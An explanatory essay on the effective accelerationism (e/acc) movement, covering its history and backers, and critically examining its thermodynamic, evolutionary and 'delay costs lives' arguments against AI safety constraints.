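# Effective accelerationism and AI founders who reject safety constraints

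## Who the accelerationists are and how to tell belief from talk

Effective accelerationism, usually shortened to e/acc and pronounced "ee-ack", is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its supporters want people to build AI and other technology as fast as possible and oppose attempts to restrain it. The name is a pun on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and effort. Many effective altruists have come to see advanced AI as a danger to human survival. In e/acc slang, anyone who expects such a catastrophe is a "doomer", and anyone who wants to slow AI is a "decel", short for decelerationist.

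The movement was never large. It drew attention because some people who adopted its label had money and companies behind them, including Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), and Garry Tan, president of Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups. The broader term "accelerationist" covers anyone who publicly argues that slowing AI does more harm than good, whether or not they use the e/acc label. It is hard to tell whether such people act on their stated beliefs, because an investor in AI has a financial reason to oppose limits on it, whatever he thinks about the future of civilisation.

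### From Nick Land to the manifesto

The word "accelerationism" is older than the movement. The British philosopher Nick Land, who worked with a circle of writers around the University of Warwick in the 1990s, saw capitalism as a force with its own momentum that remakes society and may eventually leave humans behind. He wanted this process to continue unrestrained. Other writers adopted the idea hoping that pushing capitalism hard enough would lead to something beyond it.

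Nadia Asparouhova, a writer on technology culture, traces e/acc in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* to a handful of pseudonymous Twitter accounts early in the Covid pandemic. Their owners, many of them engineers at large technology companies, began meeting late at night on Twitter Spaces, the site's voice-chat rooms. They were bored by their employers' bureaucracy and tired of hearing that their industry did harm. They used pseudonyms, such as Beff Jezos and bayeslord, because speaking openly might have got them into trouble at work.

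In a conversation with Andreessen, preserved as diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), the founders recalled sessions of five to twenty people at three or four in the morning. They bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety researchers, and a friend they knew as Zesty came up with the movement's name. bayeslord called it a "joke label" for beliefs that many people already held. He added that the group had been too busy to write long rebuttals of its critics, and that this turned out to help because a vague doctrine gave opponents little to attack. The vagueness also makes the tag in someone's profile a weak guide to what that person thinks.

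Jezos announced the movement in May 2022 in a tweet he later admitted was partly a joke. That same month, he and three other pseudonymous writers published a newsletter about it. On 10 July, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published a fuller statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which tried to derive the case for speed from thermodynamics and evolution. A footnote credits Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and the text refers readers to an earlier "original post" by someone called Swarthy, so no single author settles what e/acc means.

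Two events then gave the group an audience. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop work for at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. More than a thousand people signed at the outset, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. Asparouhova thinks e/acc was really reacting to technologists who had begun to worry in public about their own work, which looked like a loss of nerve to other technologists.

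By September 2023, Andreessen and Tan had "e/acc" in their profiles (The Irish Times, 2023). Asparouhova lists other sympathisers, some of whom used the tag: Chris Prucha, co-founder of the software company Notion; Ciaran Lee, co-founder of Intercom; and Jim O'Neill, a science investor and former US official. Martin Shkreli, notorious for raising the price of a drug and later convicted of fraud, also added the tag, according to Mother Jones. In September 2023, Tan co-hosted a panel at which Jezos appeared on screen as a muscular, bare-chested avatar.

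The investor Andreessen (2023) published the best-known text of the period, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, on 16 October 2023. In it he wrote "We believe in accelerationism", by which he meant deliberately driving technological development forward. His techno-optimism is the view that growth, markets and technology solve human problems and that restraint is the main danger. He claimed that a campaign against technology had gone on for sixty years under names including "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics", and that slowing AI causes deaths. At the end he listed Jezos, bayeslord and Land among his "patron saints", alongside Adam Smith and Ada Lovelace.

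A month later OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Supporters of e/acc saw the dismissal as a doomer coup, probably wrongly, or at least too quickly. A person familiar with the board's thinking told the journalist Io Dodds, for *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, that fear of extinction had played little part and that the directors mainly worried that Altman was escaping their oversight.

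In December 2023, Forbes revealed, against his will, that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and had since founded Extropic, a start-up that designs AI hardware. Few people had known of the connection until then (Fortune, 2023). Verdon went on to argue for e/acc under his own name.

Dodds's portrait from early 2024 gives some idea of the movement's size. Malcolm Collins, who campaigns for higher birth rates and was looking for allies, found no conferences, meetings or foundations, only memes, blog posts and a loose network of people. About 65 people attended a gathering organised by Rohan Pandey, an AI research engineer, though they included well-known founders and investors. Hundreds went to a November 2023 club night co-sponsored by Extropic, where banners read "ACCELERATE OR DIE".

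### The turn to party politics

At first, the movement's members said they had no party. An informal Twitter poll of supporters, reported by Asparouhova, split roughly evenly between left and right. *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), by Xenogothic, a blogger from the older accelerationist scene, reproduces a message in which Tan called e/acc "nonpartisan" and himself a moderate Democrat. Andreessen likewise called his creed a material philosophy, not a political one. David Meyer disagreed in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (2023). He read the manifesto as a defence of libertarian capitalism with a list of enemies, and argued that the direction of a society's progress is inherently political.

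Events in 2024 supported Meyer's argument. The Nation (2024) reported in July that Musk, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and other technology figures were putting money behind Donald Trump's campaign, and The New York Review of Books found that Trump appeared to have more admirers in Silicon Valley than in earlier elections. A Tech Policy Press article goes further and traces a line from Land and the blogger Curtis Yarvin, who wants a chief executive to rule the United States as a monarch, through e/acc to Trump's second term.

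A donation to Trump's campaign is poor evidence of a view about AI, because people backed him over taxes, immigration, cryptocurrency and much else. Musk, the biggest name among the donors, had signed the pause letter sixteen months earlier. It is also unclear whether the alliance with Trump got accelerationists what they wanted. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* argues that it did not.

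### Is the movement still alive?

In a January 2025 interview with Marketplace, *Trump's election syncs up with tech backlash against gloom and guilt* (2025), Asparouhova said e/acc had been an umbrella term for several small subcultures, never a coherent ideology. She thought the label had probably peaked in 2024 and given way to a confidence that was by then common across the industry.

According to an April 2026 essay, the movement is mostly dead, and hardly anyone mentions it on Twitter or the big technology podcasts. The essayist argues that it faded because it became ordinary, not because anyone refuted it. In this account, e/acc had been a way to stand out, which stopped working once everybody agreed that AI mattered, and meanwhile the public had begun to associate AI with lost jobs and a flood of mediocre products. Others online recall large e/acc meetups in London that have since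 stopped.

Verdon evidently disagrees. In 2026 he debated Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum who wants to speed up protective technologies first. In July the physicist Steve Hsu interviewed him for a podcast and a documentary film. *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism* discusses at length AI doom, a pause in AI development, and whether "doomers" would centralise power.

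A founder who still gives interviews is weak evidence that the movement is alive, though, and the evidence of decline looks better, even if it is impressionistic. Nobody seems to have counted profiles or posts over time. But while the label has declined, Maréchal, a critic who speaks of a "cult", and Asparouhova, who is sympathetic, agree that the outlook spread well beyond the people who once used the label. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, written in September, Maréchal (2026) complains that the idea of a duty to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system at least as capable as people across the board) as quickly as possible is no longer on the fringe. Her example is SpaceX's pitch to investors before its stock market flotation that June, much of which rested on the claim that such systems are close. Searching only for "e/acc" in profiles in 2026 would therefore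 miss most of the accelerationists with any power.

### Label, conviction and laxity

It follows that "accelerationist" can blur together three kinds of people and companies that have little in common except speed.

People who use the e/acc label don't agree with one another. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist who invests in AI, told Dodds that e/acc means curing the harms of progress with more progress, and he worries about clerical workers in Pakistan and Indonesia whose jobs AI may take. Pandey told the same reporter that builders of AI carry out the "thermodynamic will of the universe". Not everyone who uses the label rejects safety work, and someone could use it and still run a careful laboratory. bayeslord has said that making AI reliable is valuable, and that he opposes fear as a guide and people who use fear to gain power.

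Other investors and founders reject caution for their own reasons, without using the label. Andreessen is a borderline case. In the 2023 conversation, he called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist" and asked the movement's founders whether he counted as one of them. His argument was about economics and politics, not physics. He said that growth had stagnated since the 1970s and that without growth, politics becomes a fight over shares. Jezos replied, "Nailed it." People with this sort of view matter more than the movement itself because they decide what gets funded and released.

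Finally, some companies are lax without holding any theory about the benefits of speed. They skip a test because they are short of staff, a rival is about to launch, or nobody senior thought about it. Competition can produce the same drift even in a company with lofty aims and no belief in accelerationism. Dodds traces this drift at OpenAI, which began as a non-profit in 2015 and promised in 2018 that its primary duty was to humanity. The cost of training large models led it to create a profit-making arm in 2019. It became more secretive and later relaxed a ban on military uses.

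A release by a convinced accelerationist and a release by a lax company can look identical from outside, but the two differ in how they respond to a proposed safety rule. A lax company will often accept a rule that also binds its competitors, because its concern was falling behind them. A company whose leaders think that delaying AI kills people has a reason to fight even that rule.

### Why a small group could matter

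Accelerationists are a worry because, for some AI risks, the least careful developer can set the level of danger for everyone. Their opinions would matter little if they were a few dozen enthusiasts with no access to powerful systems.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten companies each have a system capable of causing a disaster. Nine are careful and each has a 0.1% chance of causing one, while the tenth has a 10% chance. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one disaster is 1 − (0.999⁹ × 0.9), or about 10.8%. Even if the nine careful companies eliminated their own risk, the probability would fall only to 10%, because almost all of the risk comes from the tenth.

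This applies to a careless company only if its system is capable enough. That is why so much of the argument concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given time. A reckless company three years behind the frontier can do harm, but probably of a kind that others have already seen and prepared for.

The damage must also be hard to reverse. Open weights are the clearest case. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training that determine its behaviour. A company that keeps them on its own servers can withdraw a model, block a user or repair a fault. If it publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it privately and alter it, including by training it to stop refusing requests, and the company can't recall the copies. Publishing weights also has large benefits, because outsiders can study the model and no single firm controls access to it.

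Verdon accepts part of this. In the 2023 conversation he granted that more variety in what people build brings "more potential for downside", but said it also brings more potential for upside. That is a good answer for ordinary products, because customers drop the failures and keep the successes. It is weaker if a single failure can spoil the results of all the other experiments. Accelerationists and their critics disagree about how likely such a failure is and whether society could recover from it. Careful developers might also use their own powerful systems to limit the damage from a careless developer, in which case the arithmetic above is too pessimistic.

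A small group can have influence without building anything. A few investors can fund companies that would otherwise not exist, or help defeat a law that would have bound everyone.

### A test for belief in practice

The philosophy may not matter. Molly White, a critic of the technology industry, argues in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that effective altruism and e/acc both put a "thin philosophical veneer" on Silicon Valley's usual impulses. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Dodds that competitive pressure best explains the main events in AI and that ideologies don't matter much. He suspects that well-paid researchers take comfort in e/acc because it lets them see themselves as heroes. If White and Hendrycks are right, companies run by accelerationists should behave much like other companies in the same position.

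That is something one can check. A belief shows in practice when someone acts on it at a cost, or acts differently from rivals who face the same incentives. The reasoning is ordinary probability:

odds of belief after seeing an act = odds before × (chance of the act if the person believes ÷ chance of the act if not)

When a person would be about as likely to do something whether or not they believed in the cause, the fraction is close to 1 and we learn almost nothing from the act. For example, a true believer and a cynic with the same AI investments would both write that regulation is harmful. The fraction grows only when the act goes against the person's self-interest.

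In 2022, an engineer at a large company who argued for e/acc under his own name risked trouble with his employer. By late 2023, using the e/acc tag could bring invitations to parties with investors. As the tag became less risky to use, an observer could infer less from it about the person using it.

Verdon is a harder case. By his own account, as Asparouhova relates it, he left his job in disgust after three years, sold his car, moved in with his parents, and eventually took out a loan to start a company, spending $100,000 on processors. These sacrifices show that he believed in his company. They are weaker evidence that he believed in acceleration, because founders with no philosophy make similar sacrifices and a company that sells AI hardware gains from faster AI whatever its founder believes.

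A sincere accelerationist whose interests always match his convictions will never have to sacrifice anything for them, so he will never pass the test. Failing it therefore doesn't show that he is insincere, but it does suggest that his belief wasn't needed to explain his conduct.

Four kinds of conduct leave enough of a public trail to be worth checking:

- Products and releases. Two sorts of document help. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, its risks and the safety tests it went through. A safety framework is a set of published rules that states which dangerous abilities the developer tests for and what it will do on finding them. A missing or late system card means more if companies of similar size, with similar models, publish theirs on time. A twelve-person start-up is not a fair match for a company with thousands of staff. Releasing open weights is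 ambiguous: a company that trails its rivals may do it to win users, while one that leads gives away something it could have sold.
- Investments. Backing a fast-growing AI company needs no explanation beyond the hope of profit. Turning down a promising company because its founders are too cautious would be informative, as would keeping money in one that loses it for the sake of the cause.
- Hiring. The number of people a company employs to test its models for danger is a choice that costs salaries, so it can reveal priorities. So can what it asks of applicants, and whether people take lower pay to work there.
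- Lobbying. Most firms oppose rules that would cost them money. The telling case is a firm that fights a rule from which it would gain, for instance one that burdens its competitors more heavily.

The lobbying test applies equally to companies that profess caution. Accelerationists often accuse them of regulatory capture, in which firms use the regulations that govern them to protect themselves from competitors. Asparouhova reports that onlookers suspected OpenAI of this in 2023. A large laboratory that asks for expensive safety rules may be sincere, or it may want them because smaller rivals can't afford to comply. Its request is stronger evidence of sincerity if the rules would also delay its own next model.

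## The argument from thermodynamics and evolution

Most arguments for building AI quickly concern money, lives or the balance of power, and people who have never heard of e/acc make them too. The argument from physics is the movement's own. Verdon and bayeslord set it out in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of terse points, and Verdon restated it at length in his 2026 interview with Hsu on the podcast Manifold. The original reasoning goes roughly like this:

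1. Life began when matter with energy flowing through it rearranged itself so as to capture more of that energy and keep itself going. The physicist Jeremy England calls this kind of process dissipative adaptation.
2. By a theorem of statistical physics, the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder). Evolution by natural selection is a special case.
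3. Intelligence is the same process on a shorter timescale, since an organism that spots patterns finds more resources. Consciousness appears once intelligence is large and layered enough.
4. Companies, states and other groups are "meta-organisms", which compete for resources in their turn. Capitalism steers resources to the useful ones, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
5. Such a system adapts faster when its parts differ more. Central control suppresses the differences, so in the long run a controlled society falls behind a free one.
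6. People should therefore help the process along and follow the "will of the universe" towards bigger and smarter civilisations.
7. None of this requires intelligence to be biological. Spreading to the stars will take non-biological minds, and loyalty to the human form will one day look like the belief that the sun goes round the Earth.

A stronger version of the argument omits the "will of the universe", a phrase the original also puts in quotation marks, and starts from survival. Anything that lasts in a changing world has to keep finding energy and adjusting to its surroundings. Hsu imagines a world split into two regions, one that slows AI down and one that lets it advance unchecked, and expects the fast region to make the slow one irrelevant. If he is right, anyone who wants something to last, whether a family, a nation or the species, has a reason to want more knowledge and energy.

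Verdon's current view is close to this. He argues that every lifelike system must predict its surroundings to avoid fatal surprises, so the systems that last in a complicated world are the ones that get smarter. He measures progress on the Kardashev scale, a logarithmic measure of the energy a civilisation captures. He also wants more intelligence from each watt, which is what his company Extropic sells. His slogan "accelerate or die" is partly a forecast that people who stop adapting will get "faded out". He used to want no centralisation but now thinks some balance is right, with a few simple controls at the top, like a central bank's interest rate. He might accept some AI regulation one day, but for now he thinks none is best.

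### What the Crooks relation compares

The word "exponentially" in the argument comes from a result that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that checks e/acc's physics in detail, explains it with billiards. Imagine filming the balls as friction slows them to a stop. Run backwards, the film looks absurd, because the cloth would have to gather up its scattered heat and kick the balls into motion. The laws of mechanics allow this, but it is fantastically unlikely. The Crooks relation gives the odds:

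P(forward) / P(reverse) = exp(W_diss / kT)

W_diss is the dissipated work, the energy that went in as useful work and was wasted. T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. Their product, kT, is roughly the energy of a molecule's random motion, about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. If a process dissipates 10 kT, the right-hand side is e¹⁰, so the process is about 22,000 times more likely than its reverse. At 20 kT, it is nearly 500 million times more likely.

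The relation only compares how likely a path is with how likely the same path is in reverse, but Verdon and bayeslord treat it as a ranking of futures, with the most dissipative at the top. In an invented example, a molecule can change shape by two routes. Route A dissipates 10 kT and happens once in a million tries. Route B dissipates 2 kT and happens once in ten tries. Under the relation, the reverse of A happens about once in 22 billion tries, and the reverse of B about once in 74. B is 100,000 times as common as A, even though it dissipates less.

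To compare the two routes, one has to divide one relation by the other:

P(A) / P(B) = [P(A reversed) / P(B reversed)] × exp((W_A − W_B) / kT)

The extra dissipation helps A by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000, but the term in square brackets hurts it by a factor of about 300 million. That term depends on how hard each route is to travel in either direction (A may have to cross a high energy barrier, for instance), and finding it requires studying the particular system. Marsh (2022) makes the same point in an introduction to the field, *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*. A path that absorbs work is more likely than its own reversal, but not necessarily more likely than a completely different path from the same starting point.

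The formula also has no term for how fast a change happens. If a catalyst makes a reaction and its reverse both a thousand times faster, the ratio stays the same. Burning a sheet of paper would dissipate plenty of energy, but the paper can lie in a drawer for a century without catching fire. So even a correct reading of the relation gives no reason to expect a dissipative future soon, let alone to hurry towards it.

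### What England himself claims

In an early paper, *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, England (2012) calculated the minimum heat that something must give off when it copies itself. The minimum is higher when the copying is faster or the copies last longer, because in both cases the process rarely runs in reverse. He estimated that *E. coli* bacteria dividing every 20 minutes give off less than three times this minimum.

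The bound can also rule out some kinds of self-replication. A small self-copying RNA molecule that doubles every hour has to release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and its reaction supplies about 10. DNA is far more durable, so to double at the same rate it would have to release at least 16, more than the reaction supplies. England thought this might be relevant to why early life used RNA.

The mathematical physicist David Ruelle reworked the derivation on different assumptions in *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015). He found the physics credible and concluded that a replicator that dissipates more heat has the potential to grow faster. This is about as close as this line of work comes to e/acc, but Ruelle claims only a potential. Growth requires releasing a minimum amount of heat, and a bacterium that leaked extra heat to no purpose would easily exceed that minimum without growing any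 faster.

*Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (Kolchinsky, 2024) disputes even that link. Kolchinsky accepts the underlying thermodynamics but rejects this use of it. He points out that the bound has to hold for populations of every size. If each replicator copies itself and turns back into its raw materials at fixed rates, the dissipation needed per copy rises without limit as the population grows, which is impossible. When real bacteria die, they break down into waste rather than back into sugar and oxygen. This is a separate process from copying, and Kolchinsky argues that no universal law connects the two.

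The paper that Verdon and bayeslord cite does compare one future with another. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, derive an equation for which of two outcomes a driven system is likelier to reach, where "driven" means that some outside force keeps doing work on it. Four things count in an outcome's favour:

- it covers more of the possible arrangements of the atoms
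- few barriers separate it from the starting point
- the route to it dissipates a lot of heat on average
- the route does so reliably, without large fluctuations

So dissipation does favour some futures, all else being equal. As an illustration, they imagine a particle sitting between two identical neighbouring sites. An outside force shakes the left-hand site and the barrier in front of it, so that the chance of hopping back stays the same on both sides. By their formula, with a barrier of 10 kT, a hop to the left is about 27 times likelier than a hop to the right, averaged over a cycle, and only the leftward hop dissipates energy. But they had to contrive the example to hold everything else equal. They also note that driven systems can give off a lot of heat while cycling through the same states. They call the step from such models to large, complicated systems a "plausibility argument".

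England continued to hedge in *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly* (2015), where he proposed a mechanism that "may be applicable in a broad class of driven many-body systems". A commenter on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* quotes his warning to readers that it should seem "too simple an idea to be true". The evidence so far is mixed. Perunov and his co-authors mention a simulated chemical mixture that came to resonate at the frequency at which it was driven. But Marsh quotes a report of a later simulation by England's group in which the final states were worse at absorbing work than the states they came from.

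None of this is about minds or markets. In the Nautilus profile *How Do You Say Life in Physics* (2016), England avoids the word "consciousness" because he finds it too loaded. The closest a physicist comes to the economic claim is Buchanan's *Nature Physics* column, *Dissipate to replicate* (2015). Buchanan notes that economies use more energy as they grow, which seems to fit England's picture crudely. He asks whether a general principle lies behind this and answers, "Who knows."

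The LessWrong essay applies the theory to larger systems and finds little support for it. If a tree and its soil are sealed in a box that only radiation can cross, sunlight comes in and heat goes out at about the same rate whether the tree is alive or has rotted away. Mercury receives roughly as much sunlight in total as the Earth and turns it all into heat without any life. A forest is darker than sand and absorbs more light, but that difference is too modest to support a claim about the destiny of civilisation. Nothing outside the universe does work on it, so England's assumptions don't hold at that scale.

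In the essay's best example, a tonne of nutrients produces far more entropy when dropped into a black hole than when used to breed bacteria.

Verdon's 2026 version answers this by counting the free energy that a civilisation captures and uses to maintain itself and grow. A black hole doesn't use energy this way. The new measure is more sensible, but the Crooks theorem doesn't support it, because the exponent in the theorem contains wasted energy and gives no exponential advantage to energy well spent. Verdon may find other mathematics that supports it. He says he is preparing papers with followers of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose theory holds that living things act to keep their "free energy" low. In that theory, the term means roughly how badly a system's expectations fit its experience, so Verdon will have to show how it relates to physical energy, such as sunlight.

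### Variance and the failures that everybody shares

The evolutionary half of the argument is stronger. It rests on a theorem by the British statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher. The *Notes* state that average fitness in a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, or how much fitness differs among its members. Fitness here means only the number of descendants.

In a population split equally between two groups of bacteria, members of one group might leave 1.0 descendants each per round and members of the other 1.2. The mean number of descendants, or mean fitness, is 1.1, and the variance is 0.1 squared, or 0.01, because each group lies 0.1 from the mean. After one round, the faster-growing group makes up 1.2/2.2 of the population, or about 54.5%, and mean fitness has risen to about 1.109. The rise is the variance divided by the original mean, 0.01/1.1, or about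 0.009. If the groups had fitness 0.6 and 1.6 instead, the mean would still be 1.1, but the variance would be 0.25 and the rise 25 times as large.

Verdon applies this to companies, technologies and policies. A market, he says, has many walkers exploring a landscape of ideas, and even a very clever central planner can only try a few things at a time. He points to San Francisco, where start-up programmes such as Y Combinator back a great many odd ideas and a few of them pay for everything. As an account of why markets find things that planners miss, this is hard to fault. (Whether regulators could ever know enough to do better is a separate argument.)

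But in Fisher's example, the failures drop out one at a time, as bad products do in a market. The calculation changes if one member's failure can destroy the whole population.

Suppose each round of experiments carries a 5% chance of killing everyone. The chance of surviving 20 rounds is then 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, however much the average outcome improved along the way. If caution cut the risk to 0.1% a round, the chance would be 98%. An accelerationist could reply that faster growth makes up for the risk. In expected value it might, since about 5% extra growth per round would be enough. But that expected value averages a minority of very rich worlds with a majority in which nobody is left. It would also be an odd reply from Verdon, who says he wants to maximise the "coherence time of civilization", meaning how long it holds together. Civilisation would last 20 rounds on average at a 5% risk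 per round, compared with 1,000 at 0.1%.

Hsu suggested to Verdon that most people who worry about AI would happily accept all the variance they could get if someone reduced the risk of things going very badly wrong for humans. Verdon replied that "you can't make that trade", because disruptive innovation comes from the same rare, unpredictable events. He said that a society that limits these events becomes rigid, and that rigid systems fail when the world changes.

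Verdon has a point about stiffness, because too little variety can also produce a failure that everybody shares. A country that plants a single variety of potato can lose the whole crop to one disease. But people often make the trade he calls impossible. Laboratories test thousands of compounds and keep the dangerous ones behind sealed doors. Limited liability lets investors back wild ideas without risking their houses, and probably leads to more such ideas. Verdon's own comparison with stock market investors works because shareholders can lose only what they put in.

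The numbers above are invented, and most accelerationists would say the real chance of one AI project ruining everything is far below 5%. They may be right, but then the case for speed depends on that estimate, which Fisher's theorem doesn't provide.

### From what happens to what ought to happen

Even if the physics were sound and the universe did drift towards civilisations that capture more energy, it wouldn't follow that anyone should help. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that writers on morals move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining the step. An argument needs a moral premise to reach a moral conclusion. A reader commenting on the *Notes* made the point with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills her nutrients to return to the soil.

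The LessWrong essay adds that high infant mortality was also natural, and people chose to resist it. A person who falls out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to obey gravity. If people can choose whether to follow the universe's preference, that preference can't be very strong.

Verdon wavers on whether progress is inevitable. In the interview he says it is, and that he is at peace with every possible future, since "anything that can happen will happen". But he also describes a nightmare in which a world government takes over AI research and stifles progress, and he credits e/acc with helping to prevent excessive regulation. The most charitable reading is that he thinks progress tends to continue over very long periods, with setbacks along the way. Human extinction could then be one of those setbacks, and the long-term trend would not reassure people living through one.

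Verdon's best reply is "accelerate or die." It can be read as conditional advice that people who want to persist should accelerate. This reading avoids Hume's problem of deriving an "ought" from an "is", because the "ought" comes from a desire to persist, which most people have. But it leaves unclear what would persist. Verdon says that a species that stays the same gradually dies out, while one that changes very fast loses its resemblance to what it was. Someone who cares about human beings in particular may therefore find that acceleration also leads to their disappearance.

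Hsu raised this on behalf of people who are, as he put it, wedded to their ape bodies. Verdon answered that such attachments exist because ancestors without them left no descendants, and that people should take a more impartial view. But the wish to persist evolved for the same reason, so if that origin counts against the attachment to our bodies, it also counts against the wish to persist.

In another reply, Verdon argues against hedonic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and freedom from pain are good in themselves, which he associates with effective altruism. He says pain is a noisy signal that one's survival is in danger, so it makes more sense to pursue survival directly. He thinks people who pursue pleasure end up with slot machines and drugs. That is a fair worry about hedonism, and many philosophers share it. But the fact that pain evolved as a warning doesn't show that it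 matters only as a warning. A dying patient's pain can no longer help her survive, yet a good nurse still relieves it. Hedonism is also not the only alternative to pursuing survival, since one can value friendship, knowledge or freedom without thinking they are all forms of pleasure.

He also argues that energy is objective in physics while suffering isn't, and recalls asking his critics, "What is suffering?" Energy is certainly easier to measure, but that doesn't make it worth maximising. A civilisation can use physics to measure how much energy it uses, but someone still has to decide what the energy is for.

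The lack of allegiance to biology is easier to defend than it may sound. If a machine could think and feel, it would be strange to say its life counted for nothing because it ran on silicon. That is a reason to treat such machines well, but not to let them replace people. In 2026 Verdon mostly talks about symbiosis. He wants AI to lengthen human lives and improve human genes, and he says nobody has to leave their brain behind.

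### Unconscious winners and single winners

If machines inherit the future, it matters a great deal whether they are conscious. Philosophers call a being that behaves intelligently but has no inner experience a "zombie." A galaxy full of zombies might capture a tremendous amount of energy with nobody there to enjoy it. Verdon and bayeslord told readers not to worry, because zombies would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage to conscious minds.

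They gave no argument for this beyond suggesting that consciousness arises automatically with enough intelligence. Selection works on what a thing does. If consciousness makes a mind better at getting resources, selection may well favour it. If an unconscious mind could do everything equally well, selection would favour neither, and if consciousness also used extra energy, selection would favour the unconscious mind. Nobody knows which of these is true. The LessWrong essay notes that the best possible replicator might be a "mindless paperclipper", after a well-known thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. By England's figures, one of the most efficient replicators is *E. coli*, which few people think is conscious.

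Another objection, raised in July 2026 by roon, a pseudonymous AI researcher with a large following on Twitter, is that one replicator could take almost everything. Fisher's arithmetic shows how. If the two groups of bacteria, with fitness 1.0 and 1.2, grow for 50 rounds, the fitter group will outnumber the other by about 9,000 to one. Mean fitness will be almost 1.2, and the variance will be almost zero. Unless mutation or invention keeps supplying new differences, selection uses up the variety that e/acc wants to protect.

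An accelerationist can answer that nature hasn't produced a monopoly in billions of years. Perunov and colleagues remark that whales and plankton share an ocean because they live so differently that it makes no sense to ask which is fitter. AI systems might divide up the world the same way. But a whale can't turn itself into plankton, whereas a capable AI system could copy itself and retrain the copies for many kinds of work, so AI systems may lack the barriers that protect variety in the ocean.

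Verdon doesn't rely on nature at this point either. In the interview he calls a large gap in AI capabilities the greatest danger, because whoever is ahead could dominate everyone else. He wants people to contribute to open-source AI and join smaller laboratories so that no single system gets too far ahead. So he thinks that competition left to itself could end very badly and that people should act now to prevent that. People who want limits on AI reason in much the same way, though most fear something else.

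## The argument that delay costs lives

Andreessen argues for speed without relying on physics. He says that if AI can prevent deaths, anyone who slows it down lets people die who might have lived. He didn't check this argument with arithmetic, but more careful writers have.

### What the manifesto claims

In the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen starts from the premise that "everything good is downstream of growth". He writes that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Since populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, he argues, only technology can keep growth going indefinitely.

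Andreessen then relies on markets to choose the technologies, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that no central planner can know everything that millions of buyers and sellers collectively know. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. Because the other 98% goes to everyone else, Andreessen calls innovation philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio".

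In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", Marc Andreessen describes AI as a "universal problem solver" that can address common causes of death, "from car crashes to pandemics to wartime friendly fire". He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that it is "a form of murder" to let people die by preventing the AI that would have saved them.

Most economists would accept something close to the claim about growth. The 50:1 ratio is less reliable, because it describes how sellers and the public divide the benefits of an invention and leaves out harm to people who had no part in the sale. Nordhaus won his Nobel prize for work on climate change, the standard example of such harm. Andreessen answers that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology creates.

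The weakest part of Andreessen's argument is the word "murder", because many ordinary precautions cause deaths in the same sense. While doctors spend a year testing a drug that turns out to work, some patients die without it. Nobody calls the doctors murderers, because untested drugs kill people too. Judging a delay requires weighing the deaths it causes against the deaths it prevents, and Andreessen counts only the deaths it causes.

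Near the end he lists his enemies, which he says are bad ideas and not bad people. They include stagnation, central planning, bureaucracy, monopolies, regulatory capture and the credentialed expert who is "playing God with everyone else's lives". He names existential risk as part of the campaign against technology but gives no argument about it. The nearest he comes is a line saying techno-optimists believe in neither utopia nor apocalypse. He doesn't discuss safety teams at AI companies either.

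Andreessen also criticizes the precautionary principle, which in its strict form means holding back a new technology until someone shows that it is safe. He thinks it would have prevented "virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire", and he says its inventors wanted to stop civilian nuclear power. That history is doubtful, since lawyers usually trace the principle to West German clean-air policy in the 1970s. But nuclear power is his best example. Smoke from coal has killed far more people than reactors have, so countries that burned coal because they feared reactors probably did lose lives through caution. Whether caution about AI would also cause deaths depends on how bad an AI accident could be.

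### Andreessen before and after the manifesto

Four months earlier, on 6 June 2023, Andreessen had published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. Shin (2023) quotes him calling AI "quite possibly the most important—and best—thing our civilization has ever created". Gordon reported in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* (2023) that Andreessen attacked "doomers" and "thought police" in the essay, which was almost 7,000 words long.

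Unlike the manifesto, the essay contains an argument about extinction. Andreessen called the idea that AI will decide to kill everyone a category error. He wrote that evolution gave animals a drive to survive and compete, whereas AI is code that people build, own and control. In its summary of a podcast from the same month, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), his firm, a16z, calls fears of existential catastrophe "misplaced" and says that open markets, rather than regulation, should shape AI.

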